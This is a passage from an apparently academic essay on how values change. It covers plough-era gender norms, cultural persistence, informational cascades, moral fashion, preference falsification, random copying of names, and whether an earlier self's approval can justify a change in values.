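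Morris begins with an old farmer he met in Greece in 1982. The farmer was riding a donkey while his wife walked beside him with a heavy sack. When someone asked why she wasn't riding, he answered that she didn't have a donkey. Morris thinks that the answer made sense to the couple because they lived in a farming world, and that each age gets the thought it needs.

Christine Korsgaard, a moral philosopher at Harvard, replies in the same volume. She distinguishes "positive values", which people actually hold, from "real moral values", which they ought to hold. Morris explains the positive values. But the farmer presumably thought his wife really ought to walk, and he would not have defended this by saying it helped his society capture energy. Korsgaard doubts that values could serve the function Morris gives them if the people who held them saw them only as a means of capturing energy. In his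 reply, Morris doesn't accept that real moral values exist apart from the ones people hold.

Korsgaard's distinction holds whoever is right about this. Suppose Morris has found the true V, with energy as s. Then a society that takes up farming and starts to believe in the authority of husbands passes the test of changed circumstances. Passing shows that its members had a good reason for the change only if a value is justified when it suits the energy system, and Morris's history can't establish that. That claim is also hard to accept from the point of view of the wife, who lived under the same energy system as her husband and carried the sack.

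### Norms that outlived the plough

Farming also provides some of the best evidence that values can outlast the circumstances that produced them. In 1970 the economist Ester Boserup proposed that the plough made farming men's work. A plough takes a lot of upper-body strength to pull or to control behind an animal, and ploughing is hard to combine with looking after children, whereas hoeing can be interrupted at any time. Where men ploughed and women worked at home, people came to believe that women belonged at home.

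Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013), in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, tested this with the Ethnographic Atlas, a database of 1,265 pre-industrial societies. Women did less of the farm work in societies that used the plough, by 0.88 points on a five-point scale. The economists then matched 7,612 modern languages to these societies to estimate what share of each country's people descend from plough users.

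Their main comparison adjusts for present income and for historical differences such as climate and political organisation. After these adjustments, the rate of female participation in the labour force is about 12 percentage points lower in a country whose people all descend from plough users than in one where nobody does. The average rate is 51 per cent. The share of firms with a female owner is about 15 points lower, and women's share of seats in parliament is about 5 points lower, though the difference in parliament appears only after adjusting for income.

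Societies that already wanted women at home may have been quicker to take up the plough. To check this, Alesina and colleagues compared land suited to different crops. Wheat, barley and rye benefit much more from ploughing than sorghum and millet do, and soil and climate determine which of them will grow. Land suited to wheat, barley and rye predicts both historical plough use and less equal gender norms today, and the estimates based on crop suitability agree with the study's main ones. Plough use can't explain differences within western Europe, where nearly everyone's ancestors ploughed.

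Most descendants of plough users don't farm, so they seem to fail the test, like the society that stayed wary after the disease had gone. But the old belief may have changed their present circumstances. If a society's laws prevent women from owning land, parents have a practical reason to raise their daughters for the home, and the belief will pass a test that counts those laws as part of s. A value could then keep passing indefinitely because of circumstances it helped create. To avoid this, s would have to leave out circumstances that exist only because people hold the value being tested.

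Alesina and colleagues tried to separate the effects of beliefs from those of institutions by studying children of immigrants in Europe and the United States who grew up under the same laws and in the same labour markets. Those whose ancestors used the plough still held less egalitarian beliefs about gender, and the women among them were less likely to work. Laws and markets therefore can't fully explain the difference, and families must have passed down some of these beliefs.

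### When copying pays

It might seem that people who keep a value from a vanished world are simply being careless. Giuliano and Nunn (2021), in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, present a model in which many of them are doing as well as anyone else. The model has four parts:

- The environment is in one of two states, and a different action suits each. The right action earns β and the wrong one loses β.
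- In each generation there is a probability Δ of a shock, which picks the state again at random.
- Non-traditionalists pay a cost κ, smaller than β, to find out which action is right. They always earn β − κ.
- Traditionalists pay nothing and copy a random member of the previous generation.

A traditionalist does well if she copies someone who found out the answer, or who copied someone who did, as long as no shock has come since. When traditionalists are rare, she will probably copy someone who checked. As they become more common, the chain back to anyone who checked gets longer, and a shock is more likely to have happened along the way. If x is the share of traditionalists, their average payoff is β(1 − x)(1 − Δ) / (1 − x(1 − Δ)), which falls to zero when everyone copies. The types with higher payoffs have more children, so the population settles where both do equally well:

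x* = (κ − Δβ) / (κ(1 − Δ))

This holds when Δ, the chance of a shock in any generation, is below κ/β. At or above that level, nobody copies. Suppose the right action adds 10 to a person's payoff (β) and finding it subtracts 4 (κ). If shocks come in one generation in ten, about 83 per cent of people are traditionalists. That share falls to 36 per cent if shocks come in three generations in ten, and to zero at four in ten.

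With these numbers, a fifth of the traditionalists are doing the wrong thing at any time. They still average 6, the same as the people who check, because they avoid the loss of 4 that comes with checking. So a person can have a good reason to copy even when there is no longer a good reason for the custom she copies. This partly defends Daniel, who got his hatred of waste from his parents and never examined it. But the model assumes that one action really is better and that anyone can find out which by giving up κ. That suits farming methods, but for final values there may be no such answer, or nobody may know how to find it.

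The model also predicts that the weight people give to tradition follows circumstances. Giuliano and Nunn tested this with temperatures reconstructed from tree rings, ice cores and similar records. They measured how much the average temperature where each people's ancestors lived varied across 70 generations of 20 years, from 500 to 1900. They compared this variation with how people rated the importance of tradition, on a scale from 1 to 6, in the World Values Survey.

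Giuliano and Nunn found that, across 75 countries, people whose ancestors lived in a less stable climate cared less about tradition. A one-standard-deviation increase in climate instability was associated with a 0.20-point drop in the importance of tradition, or 36 per cent of a standard deviation in the countries' scores. The effect was much smaller when they compared ethnic groups within the same country, at about 5 per cent of a standard deviation in individuals' scores. The within-country comparison is more convincing because differences between countries can't explain its result.

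They also found that customs last longer where the ancestral climate was stable. In the country with the most stable ancestral climate, an extra 10 percentage points of women in the labour force in 1970 was associated with an extra 6.6 points in 2012. In the country with the least stable ancestral climate, the 1970 rate was essentially no help in predicting the 2012 rate. If this is right, no single waiting time will suit every society an investigator wants to test.

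A replication by Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2026), also titled *Understanding cultural persistence and change*, compared Giuliano and Nunn's descriptions of their individual-level regressions with the computer code and found several major inconsistencies. A published correction dealt with some of them, but others remain and affect a substantial portion of the observations. When Bertoli and colleagues made the code match the text, the relationship between climate and tradition became "more nuanced". The within-country comparison, which was the most convincing evidence on attitudes to tradition, relies on these regressions and is now the least secure part of that evidence.

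### How a means becomes an end

None of these studies shows how the conditions a person lives in lead her to value something for its own sake. Rigoli and Lennon (2025) try to explain this in *Cultural Incentive Learning*. They separate people's beliefs about which actions lead to which outcomes from how much people want each outcome, and ask only how the wants change.

One of their two mechanisms is conditioned reinforcement. In an experiment they describe, rats learned that a visual cue came before sugar. The researchers then made the sugar repellent by pairing it with a chemical that causes sickness. The rats still pressed a lever repeatedly to see the cue, although they no longer wanted the sugar. They had come to value the cue itself. The other mechanism is imitation. Young children who had no interest in plastic discs began to work for them after watching other children receive some.

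Rigoli and Lennon argue that when the structure of society changes, people face new rewards and punishments, which create new final values. In their view, imitation slows this change because most people still hold the old values and newcomers copy the majority. They give the Black Death as one example. Some historians argue that the deaths of about a third of Europeans gave the surviving peasants more bargaining power, and that these peasants then came to want freedom, as their many revolts suggest. Another example is the English textile industry, where a minority of employers may have learned to value innovation because it was profitable, while the majority kept the values of the guilds. Rigoli and Lennon present no new data, and they offer the textile example as speculation.

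If Rigoli and Lennon are right, the strict reading of the test fits human psychology badly. Cohen's argument implied that no fact can give someone a reason to change her most basic principles. Rigoli and Lennon can accept this, because conditioning doesn't work by giving reasons. Ruth may have begun to save because she feared poverty and ended up hating waste for its own sake, without ever deciding to. In that case, circumstances changed her final values without justifying the change.

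Rigoli and Lennon suggest that conditioning and imitation together let a population's values change at a balanced pace, but their example of the French serf makes this less reassuring. A serf whose lord punishes disobedience comes to value obedience as an end. His values follow his circumstances, as the theory predicts, and the change mainly benefits the lord. The serf adapts to a constraint, as Elster's fox does when it can't reach the grapes, but the serf's constraint is imposed by another person.

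### Responses that are mistakes

The serf's new value keeps him out of trouble, but people can also respond to a change in circumstances without noticing, and in a way that helps nobody. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, that ranged from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. When blue dots became rare partway through, as they did for some participants, those participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. This happened even when the experimenters warned them about the change, or told them to be consistent and paid them for it.

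The same thing happened with judgements closer to values. When threatening faces became rare, participants began to see neutral faces as threatening. In another experiment, participants acted as an ethics committee and decided which proposed studies to allow. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants began to reject innocuous ones they would have approved earlier.

These participants were responding to a real change, so they pass the test if s includes how common threats are. But the faces they judged later were no more threatening than the identical faces they had seen earlier. If anything, people have more reason to give an ambiguous face the benefit of the doubt when threats become rarer. Similarly, people in the society that sewers have made safe have less reason to be alarmed by a stranger's cough, because so few strangers now have the plague.

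Raising a standard as things improve can be reasonable. Levari and colleagues contrast a shopper who finds few yellow bananas and reasonably starts to count speckled ones as ripe with a police officer who sees fewer violent crimes and starts to count jaywalking as assault. The shopper wants the best banana available, so her standard should depend on what is in the shop, but whether an act is an assault doesn't depend on how many other assaults there were that week. Rich countries may similarly have had a good reason to stop counting a house without running water as decent once they could afford to supply it. The test is whether the people who raise a standard could defend the new one if they saw it beside the old.

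The experiments took much less time than a social change does, and they measured how people apply a concept rather than how much they care about it, so they don't establish that whole societies make this mistake. Levari argued in 2022 that an older theory can explain the effect. According to that theory, people judge each item partly by its rank among the others they have seen. When Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) told participants after each visual judgement whether they had been right, participants did not widen the category as its members became rare, and tended to miss the rare ones instead. Ethics committees and societies deciding what to condemn seldom get such feedback.

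## How fads spread and how to detect them

The test of changed circumstances is poor at catching fads because it can count other people's adoption of a value as a new circumstance. Historians can often find out whether people copied a value. To show that it was a fad, they must also show that it would not have lasted if people had judged it for themselves, which is much harder because people rarely stop watching one another. An investigator therefore needs to know how copying works and what traces it leaves.

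### Informational cascades

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) explains how a whole society can copy a mistake even when everyone in it reasons well. In its model, people decide one after another whether to adopt a behaviour that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person gets a private signal, high or low, which is right with a probability p greater than a half. Everyone sees what earlier people did, but not their signals. Anyone who finds the two options equally attractive tosses a coin.

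Suppose the behaviour is in fact good:

- The first person follows her signal, so everyone can tell what it was.
- If the second person's signal agrees with her choice, he does the same as she did. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out and he tosses a coin.
- If both of them adopted, the third person adopts too, whatever her own signal. A low signal would only cancel the first person's high one, and the second person probably had a high signal as well.
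- The fourth person knows that the third would have adopted anyway, so her choice tells him nothing. He has the same evidence as she had and also adopts, as does everyone after him.

An informational cascade starts when the first two people make the same choice, whether to adopt or to reject. If they choose differently, their choices cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first.

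A wrong cascade starts after two people if both got low signals, which has probability (1 − p)². It also starts if the first got a low signal, the second got a high one, and the coin made him reject, which has probability p(1 − p)/2. Together these come to (1 − p)(2 − p)/2. The first two people choose differently with probability p(1 − p), and then everything begins again. So W, the chance that a wrong cascade eventually starts, satisfies

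W = (1 − p)(2 − p)/2 + p(1 − p)W

and therefore

W = (1 − p)(2 − p) / (2(1 − p + p²))

If p is 0.6, W is 0.56/1.52, or about 37 per cent. The first person on her own is wrong 40 per cent of the time, so the thousands who follow her do hardly better. If 101 people voted on their private signals instead, the majority would be wrong only about 2 per cent of the time. With more accurate signals (p = 0.9), the chance of a wrong cascade falls to 6 per cent.

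Cascades are also fragile. They get no stronger as they grow, because only the choices that started them carried any information. A public report that contradicts the crowd therefore gives the next person reason to consult her own private signal, even if the report is slightly less reliable than that signal. When people conform because others punish deviants, by contrast, each new conformist makes the custom harder to break.

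People can even abandon a behaviour that is still right. In another example from Bikhchandani and colleagues, the right choice has a 5 per cent chance of switching after 100 people have chosen. With p at 0.9, the crowd's behaviour reverses more than 9 per cent of the time, because people know how little evidence the old cascade rested on. So in at least 46 per cent of these reversals, the right choice hasn't changed, and an investigator would find no new circumstance behind the reversal.

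Tonsillectomy may be a real case of a cascade. Doctors routinely removed the tonsils of millions of children without controlled studies to support the practice. In England in 1938, some regions had half the national rate and others three times the national rate, and the only explanation anyone could find was local medical opinion. Variation like this is a useful sign of a cascade, because regions with similar children should have had similar rates if doctors had judged each child independently.

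People seem to trust their own signals more than the model assumes. Georg Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined data from 13 experiments with games of this kind. The average participant went against her own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were more than two to one. That costs the participant money, but it helps those who come later, because they can learn more from her choice. Actual cascades may therefore start later and go wrong less often than those in the model.

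The model also assumes that people's signals are evidence about a right answer. Moral realists can treat moral intuitions as such evidence. For a subjectivist, people can at most copy one another's guesses about what they would care about on reflection, and they have less reason to do so the more their concerns differ. Even for a realist, not every cascade is a fad. A cascade toward the right answer spreads in the same way as one toward a wrong answer, but it would last if people judged for themselves.

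### Status and moral fashion

People in a cascade copy others because they want to be right, but Robin Hanson thinks people often copy to gain status. In *Beware Moral Fashion*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that people admire those who join a passing fashion early as well as those who help start a lasting improvement, because both groups seem perceptive and well connected. This gives people a reason to take up new fashions quickly and to drop them once enough low-status people have joined in. A new fashion can spread without being better than the last one, as long as it isn't clearly worse.

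Hanson observes that there is little fashion in nails and screws, because engineers mostly agree on what makes a good one, but a lot in clothes, music and politics, where people disagree about how much each consideration should count. He suggests this is because people don't like to admit that they are following a fashion. They want to be able to claim that the new thing is better, which is easier with clothes than with screws. It is also easy with moral values. Someone who moves from prizing loyalty to prizing independence can always find reasons to prefer independence.

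In *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson adds that modern people tend to hold more abstract values, which are harder to copy accurately. A child can copy the rule "take your shoes off at the door" exactly. To learn respect for others, she has to work out the idea from examples and may arrive at a different one from her parents'. These errors could cancel out if people learned from many separate examples, but not if they all learned from the same film.

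Hanson was responding to the programmer and essayist Paul Graham. In *What You Can't Say*, Graham (2004) argues that moral fashions are as arbitrary as fashions in clothes and just as invisible to the people who follow them. He says ambitious people adopt a moral fashion early to distinguish themselves, and a much larger group follows for fear of standing out. He thinks that moral fashions, unlike fashions in clothes, are usually created on purpose, most likely by groups powerful enough to enforce a taboo but nervous enough to need one.

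Graham suggests several ways to find such fashions:

- Ask yourself whether you have any opinions that you would be reluctant to express to your peers. If not, you probably got your opinions from them. Mapmakers used to put small deliberate errors in their maps, so that anyone who reproduced the errors gave himself away as a copyist.
- Look for labels, such as "heresy" or "defeatist", that people use to condemn an idea without claiming that it is false.
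- Compare your society with others. If many times and places have considered an idea harmless and yours forbids it, your society may be mistaken.

The first of these can show that someone copies opinions, but not which ones she copied or whether they are wrong. The comparison with other societies would have counted against the early opponents of slavery, since most societies before theirs had allowed it. Graham offers these methods only as ways to find candidates, and says people should then ask whether the forbidden idea is true. But answering that requires independent judgement about the idea, which a test for fads was supposed to supply.

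Hanson objects to the comparison for a different reason. Hemlines vary around a fixed point, but he thinks moral fashion is closer to a random walk, in which each change starts from wherever the last one ended and nothing pulls people back. He thinks this is especially true now, because selection on cultures has weakened. If morals did vary around a fixed point, people could cancel out the fashions of their own time by averaging across many periods, but in a random walk there is no particular reason to think the average of past positions is right.

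Some readers of Overcoming Bias replied that moral change has had a direction, towards more sympathy for the weak. One of them pointed out that whether this trend or randomness dominates depends on how long one watches. A steady trend grows in proportion to time, but the typical distance covered by random steps grows only with the square root of time. Suppose that each decade the trend moves a society's values by 1 unit and a random step typically moves them by 3. After one decade, the random movement is typically three times as large as the trend. After nine decades both are about 9 units, and after 36 decades the trend has covered 36 units and the random steps about 18.

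A journalist may see mostly fashion where a historian sees mostly a trend. But a trend doesn't necessarily have a good reason behind it either. If people gained status by seeming slightly more compassionate than their neighbours, values would move steadily in one direction for as long as the reward lasted.

### Professing values one does not hold

People can also misrepresent what they want because they fear how others will react. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification and examines its consequences in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). Bicchieri's groups, in which everyone follows a norm they privately dislike, are an extreme case.

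Kuran's theory explains how public values can collapse even though private values have barely changed. Suppose all ten people in a village dislike a religious rule. One will criticise it openly even if nobody else does. The other nine will join only once there are 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 critics, respectively. With only one critic, nobody else speaks, and a visitor would report that nine villagers out of ten support the rule. Now suppose one of the people who needed two critics gets a little braver and needs only one. She joins, which brings in the other person who needed two, then the one who needed three, and so on until all ten are critics. The visitor would think a fad had swept the village, although nobody's opinion of the rule had changed.

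Kuran used this theory to explain why the 1989 revolutions in eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. A few months after the Berlin Wall fell, pollsters asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected a peaceful revolution. Only 5 per cent said yes, and 76 per cent said it had taken them completely by surprise.

*Misperceived Social Norms* (Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) describes an experiment in Saudi Arabia that shows the same mechanism on a smaller scale. Most of the young married men surveyed in Riyadh privately supported women working outside the home, but underestimated how many other men agreed. The researchers told a random half the true figure. In that half, 32 per cent signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23 per cent of the rest.

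An investigator can look for preference falsification by comparing what people say in public with what they say anonymously. If the two differ, a sudden change in public values may only reveal what people already thought, so it needs no new circumstance to justify it. But Kuran argues that when people stop voicing objections to a view, the next generation grows up without hearing them and may come to hold the view sincerely. An anonymous survey would then show no difference between public and private opinion.

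### Random copying as a baseline

One way to detect a good reason is to work out what would happen if people had no reasons. *Random drift and culture change* (Bentley, Hahn and Shennan, 2004) does this with a model from population genetics. At each step, a new set of N people replaces the old one. Each person invents something with a small probability μ, and otherwise copies a random person from the previous step.

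In simulations by Bentley and colleagues, a few variants become extremely common and most stay rare. The proportion of variants with frequency v is roughly C/v^α, where C and α are constants. If α is 2, for example, there are a hundredth as many variants at ten times the frequency. They found the same pattern in the first names of 6.3 million Americans sampled from the 1990 census, which included 4,275 female names and 1,219 male ones. The value of α was 1.93 for women and 1.73 for men. They also found it in 35 decorative motifs on pottery made in a German valley over about 400 years around 5000 BC. The simulation fitted citations of American patents less well, because it could not reproduce their high value of α.

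Random copying also keeps turning obscure variants into popular ones by chance alone, as Bentley, Lipo and colleagues (2007) showed in *Regular rates of popular culture change reflect random copying*. In their simulations, the number of new entries in a chart of the top y variants is about y√μ at each step, whatever the size of the population. The Billboard album chart behaved much like this. About 5.6 per cent of its albums left each week for more than 20 years, even when the chart grew from 150 places to 200. So a value's rise from obscurity to popularity is not by itself evidence that the value has any merit.

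A change that doesn't fit random copying may still have happened without a good reason. An earlier study of American dog breeds by some of the same researchers found that Dalmatians were an exception to random copying. They attributed this to Disney's re-release of *101 Dalmatians*, which didn't make Dalmatians better pets.

A good fit doesn't prove random copying either. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that the result can look the same as chance if changing conditions keep changing which variant is best. In *Inferring processes of cultural transmission*, O'Dwyer and Kandler (2017) analyzed a complete record of Australian baby names. The rare names didn't look like random copying, but the popular ones did, so a study of only the popular names would have missed the difference. A simulation in which parents were biased against new names reproduced the whole record.

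*Measuring frequency-dependent selection in culture* (Newberry and Plotkin, 2021) tracks how the popularity of each name changed from year to year, using records of 245 million Americans. Names given to about 1 in 10,000 babies grew by 1.4 per cent a year, and names given to more than 1 in 100 shrank by 1.6 per cent. Random copying would not produce this pattern, and Newberry and Plotkin reject it (p < 0.0001). They found similar patterns in France, the Netherlands and Norway. Their American analysis leaves out names rarer than 1 in 10,000, which is where new names usually start, so parents could favour uncommon names and still be wary of brand new ones, as in Australia.

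Newberry and Plotkin also found that biblical names did better than other names at every level of popularity. This suggests that a better test would be to compare equally popular values and see whether some gain more followers than others. The number of existing followers can't explain such a difference, so something about the values themselves, or about who promotes them, must. The investigator would still have to find the cause. The advantage of biblical names, for example, presumably has more to do with religion and family custom than with any merit an outsider would recognise.

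### Speed

In *How adoption speed affects the abandonment of cultural tastes* (2009), Jonah Berger and Gaël Le Mens studied about a century of first names in France and the United States and found that names that became popular faster also lost their popularity faster. They also asked expectant parents about names. The parents thought names that had risen quickly were more likely to be short-lived fads, and this made them less willing to use them.

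Unlike most of the other tests, this one gives a prediction while a value is still spreading. But researchers who study how popularity rises and falls tend to choose things that were once popular. Jerker Denrell and Balázs Kovács warned in 2015 that this biases estimates of what drives popularity, because it leaves out everything that never caught on.

The mechanism behind fads in names may not carry over to values either. Parents avoid a name that looks like a fad because they don't want their child to seem like a follower of fashion. Someone who is convinced that torture is wrong doesn't start to doubt it because too many other people agree. Values can also change fast for good reasons. If doctors announced that a common way of punishing children caused brain damage, attitudes to it might change within a year, and nobody should expect them to change back as quickly.

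### Arguments and opinion

If people change their values for reasons, the side with better arguments should tend to win. Pontus Strimling and colleagues (2019) tested a version of this in *The connection between moral positions and moral arguments drives opinion change*. Their theory builds on a finding in moral psychology that liberals and conservatives both respond to arguments about harm and fairness, while conservatives respond more than liberals to arguments about loyalty, authority and purity. An argument about harm or fairness can therefore persuade almost anyone. If people occasionally reconsider their position when they hear an argument, opinion should move towards the side with more arguments about harm and fairness.

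Strimling and colleagues asked Americans which kinds of arguments supported each side of 74 moral issues, and calculated how much more strongly arguments about harm and fairness supported one side than the other. They compared this advantage with 44 years of polling. As they had predicted, the side with the advantage gained support among both liberals and conservatives, and gained it faster when the advantage was larger. Their theory accounts for the unusually fast change in opinion on same-sex relations, which a test of speed alone would have flagged as a likely fad.

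This is some of the best evidence that moral change isn't just a random walk. If status alone drove moral change, and people could gain status from either side of an issue, we wouldn't expect the direction of change to match the arguments. But people rated the arguments after most of the change had happened, so they may have known more harm and fairness arguments for the winning side because it had won.

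The test also counts arguments without checking whether they are sound. Arguments about preventing suffering persuaded many educated people to support eugenics. Hanson can also accept the whole result, because he expects people to choose fashions they can defend. Arguments about harm and fairness may be the easiest to use in public.

### Who changes

Strimling and colleagues' theory assumes that individuals change their minds. Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey tested this assumption in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020), using answers the same Americans gave to 183 questions in three interviews, two years apart.

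Suppose Ruth is interviewed three times and gives one answer about divorce in the first interview and a different one in the second. If she has really changed her mind, her second answer should predict her third better than her first does. If she has a settled view and her answers vary with her mood, the first two answers should predict the third equally well. For each question, Kiley and Vaisey estimated how much weight to give the more recent answer when predicting the next one. The results varied but fitted settled views better than lasting change. Most of the changes were temporary or reflected measurement error. Lasting change was somewhat more common among young people and on questions about public behaviour and high-profile issues.

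*Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* (Lersch, 2023) used surveys that had followed people for much longer and found more lasting change than this. Small changes can add up. If 1 per cent of the people on one side of an issue switched permanently each year, only about 4 per cent would have switched by the end of a four-year study like Kiley and Vaisey's, but about 36 per cent would have switched over Strimling's 44 years.

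If adults rarely change their values permanently, a society's values change largely because the young acquire different values from the old, as Inglehart thought. An investigator who wants to know whether a change was a fad should then ask how young people came by the new value. The answer may not settle the question, because the young have to get most of their first values by copying someone. A fad among the young could also last for sixty years because the people who adopted it grew old without reconsidering.

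### What the tests miss

Most of the evidence from names and dogs concerns low-stakes choices among thousands of options. Moral questions often have only two sides, so there aren't many rare variants to compare with random copying. People who hold an unpopular moral view may also lose friends or jobs, which tends to favor common views, whereas parents avoid names that are too common.

A more direct approach is to give separate groups of people the same choice. A view that wins on its merits should win in most of the groups. Michael Macy and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, dividing more than 4,000 Americans into separate online groups and asking for their opinions on issues that the parties had not yet taken sides on. Some participants could see whether Democrats or Republicans in their group had so far supported each position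 more. The two parties then moved apart, but which party took which side varied from group to group, depending on what a few early participants had said.

Macy and colleagues clearly showed that people can copy their political opinions, but they chose unfamiliar issues on purpose, and participants had no time to live with their answers. Historians can't rerun the nineteenth century, but they can compare societies that had little contact with one another. If such societies adopt the same value independently, copying can't fully explain it, although similar circumstances might.

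Even a perfect test for copying wouldn't show whether people had good reasons for a change, because they can copy a correct value or reason their way to a terrible one. In the cascade model, a person who copies is responding rationally to evidence and still has a 37 per cent chance of being wrong. To call a change a fad, an investigator has to show that people wouldn't have kept the value if they had judged it for themselves, which requires some idea of how a careful person would judge it.

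### The genetic fallacy

Someone who rejects a value just because it spread as a fashion commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging whether a belief is true solely by its origin. The chemist August Kekulé said he got the idea of benzene's ring structure from a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Benzene does have a ring structure, and chemists now have plenty of better evidence for it than a daydream.

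Still, learning that a belief has a discreditable origin can be a good reason to be less confident in it. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that eating meat is wrong. Ten friends tell her that it is. If each judged independently and had a 60 per cent chance of being right, each opinion would multiply the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Ten opinions would make the odds about 58 to 1, so she should be 98 per cent confident. She then learns that nine friends copied the tenth. She now has only one independent opinion, so her confidence should drop to 60 per cent.

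Her confidence that eating meat is wrong shouldn't drop below 50 per cent, because the fact that her friends copied one another is no evidence that eating meat is acceptable. It would be evidence only if she thought they were more likely to condemn eating meat if it were harmless than if it were wrong. A belief's discreditable origin removes only the support that came from that origin, so if she has an argument of her own, such as that farming causes animals great suffering, it is as strong as it was before.

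The same reasoning applies to old values. If Daniel dismisses a new value because people copied it from one another, he should remember that he copied his hatred of waste from his parents. He might answer that his family has lived by it for generations without serious trouble. That is real evidence about thrift, because families who manage money badly usually notice the consequences. A similar history would be much weaker evidence for a value like the Greek farmer's, because the burden fell on his wife, who carried the sack.

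## Endorsement by earlier selves

Dearnaley suggests asking people who held the old value how they would judge the new one. A change passes this test if the person or society before the change would have approved of it after reflection, given the circumstances.

A change in final values can pass this test, though it would fail the test of changed circumstances. Suppose Daniel takes offence easily and wishes he cared less about his reputation. If he manages to care less, his values have changed and his circumstances haven't, but his earlier self would be pleased.

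"After reflection" can mean several things, and the verdict depends on which:

- **Actual approval:** the earlier person approved of the change, or would have if someone had asked her.
- **Informed approval:** she would have approved if she had known the relevant facts, including what her life would be like afterwards.
- **Idealised approval:** she would have approved if she had also been a better judge, perhaps calmer, more consistent or more imaginative.

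Suppose that Ruth, at sixty, no longer minds waste at all. We ask her twenty-five-year-old self, who is poor, about this. She is disgusted, so the change fails the test of actual approval. Then we tell her that she will inherit a lot of money, that she won't notice the cost of a wasted meal, and that people who go on counting pennies after they get rich often make their families miserable. She now thinks the change would be a relief, so it passes the test of informed approval. Finally, we take away her fear of poverty and let her imagine other people's hunger as vividly as her own. She realises that she hated waste partly because somebody else could have eaten the food, and that reason will still hold when she is rich. She would be glad to stop worrying about money but not to stop minding waste, so the change fails the test of idealised approval.

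Actual approval is the easiest version to check, because people leave diaries, votes and survey answers. But an earlier self may disapprove of a change only out of ignorance. Jim Rutt grew up among people who despised gay men, and as a boy he might well have rejected his later view of them if someone had described it to him. The other two versions avoid this problem, but nobody can observe what a better-informed or wiser Rutt would have said.

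### Why ask the earlier self?

There is reason to consult the earlier person, even though the later one usually knows more, because a change in values can itself produce the later approval. A successful brainwashing leaves its victim glad that it happened, so if later approval were enough, the most thorough brainwashing would pass the test most easily.

The same problem arises with milder influences. A nudge steers people's choices without forbidding any option, and one might judge a nudge legitimate if the people it steers would agree. As Pettigrew explains, L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein worry that this test fails when the choice changes what people value. If a government nudges couples into having children, they may approve of the nudge afterwards only because parenthood has changed their values.

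The earlier self's judgement came before the change, so the change can't have produced it, but something else did. If Daniel disapproves of becoming more relaxed about waste before he changes, his upbringing still influenced that disapproval, even though the change didn't.

A person who can foresee that she will approve of a change may still be wrong to approve of it now. Harman (2009) examines this kind of reasoning in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*. She once concluded that she should work on a paper rather than go to a movie because she would be glad of it the next day, and that seems like good reasoning. But a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby can also predict that she will love the child and be glad she had it, and it would be a mistake for her to conclude that she should get pregnant.

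Harman argues that the girl's later gladness would be reasonable. A mother can admit that her life would have gone much better if she had waited, and still reasonably prefer that her child exists. Harman rejects a principle she calls Reflection for Desires, which says that if a person reasonably expects to have a reasonable preference later, and doesn't expect to be worse informed or a worse judge by then, she should have that preference now. A similar principle for beliefs is more plausible, because we always aim to believe the truth, and the truth about a given matter doesn't change. Reasonable preferences can change because the people we love change, and the girl doesn't yet have a child to love.

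Harman makes the same argument about parents who decide against a cochlear implant for their deaf baby. They will love the deaf adult their baby becomes, and won't wish for a child with a completely different personality. Harman still thinks they should choose the implant, because she believes deafness limits a person's life in ways that deaf culture doesn't make up for. Many deaf people reject that belief. But her objection to justifying the choice by the parents' later gladness doesn't depend on it, since their love would make them glad whether or not deafness had been worse for their child.

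Harman's Army Reserves case is closest to our subject. Someone who likes challenging authority and doesn't mind being lazy knows that the Army would make her tough and respectful, and that she would then value being so. Harman thinks this is no reason to join. Expecting to be glad of a choice is usually good evidence that it is right, but several things can defeat that evidence. The gladness might be unreasonable or rest on misleading information. It might also come from love for a particular person, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. The last applies to most deep changes in values, because people who have changed deeply find it hard to identify with someone who hasn't.

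The choice that would bring the stronger gladness isn't always the wiser one, because the strength of the gladness may reflect love instead. Harman gives the example of Mary, who has four children and can barely support them. If Mary has a fifth, the whole family will be considerably worse off, but she will love the child and find the thought of that child not existing unbearable. If she doesn't, she will be only mildly glad that she was prudent.

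### When the earlier self lacks authority

Even if the later self is a biased judge, the earlier self may not be a good one. Parfit (1984) argues in *Reasons and Persons* that what matters in survival is psychological continuity and connectedness, which involve links such as memory, intention and character. Connectedness comes in degrees and usually weakens over time. When it is weak enough, Parfit thinks it natural to speak of successive selves, and an earlier self may seem like a different person.

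Parfit's best-known example is a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist. In middle age he does ask, and she refuses, because she made her promise to the young man and only the young man could release her from it. Parfit thinks that she can reasonably see it this way.

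Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that Parfit applies his view to only one side of the arrangement. If the older man is too different from the younger one to release his wife from her promise, then the younger man could not promise away the older man's land, because nobody can bind someone else by a promise. The wife has presumably changed over the same twenty years, so her younger self's promise may not bind her either. The husband has lost his ideals but kept some of his memories, traits and projects. If these links to his younger self leave his wife partly bound, they should also leave him partly entitled to release her.

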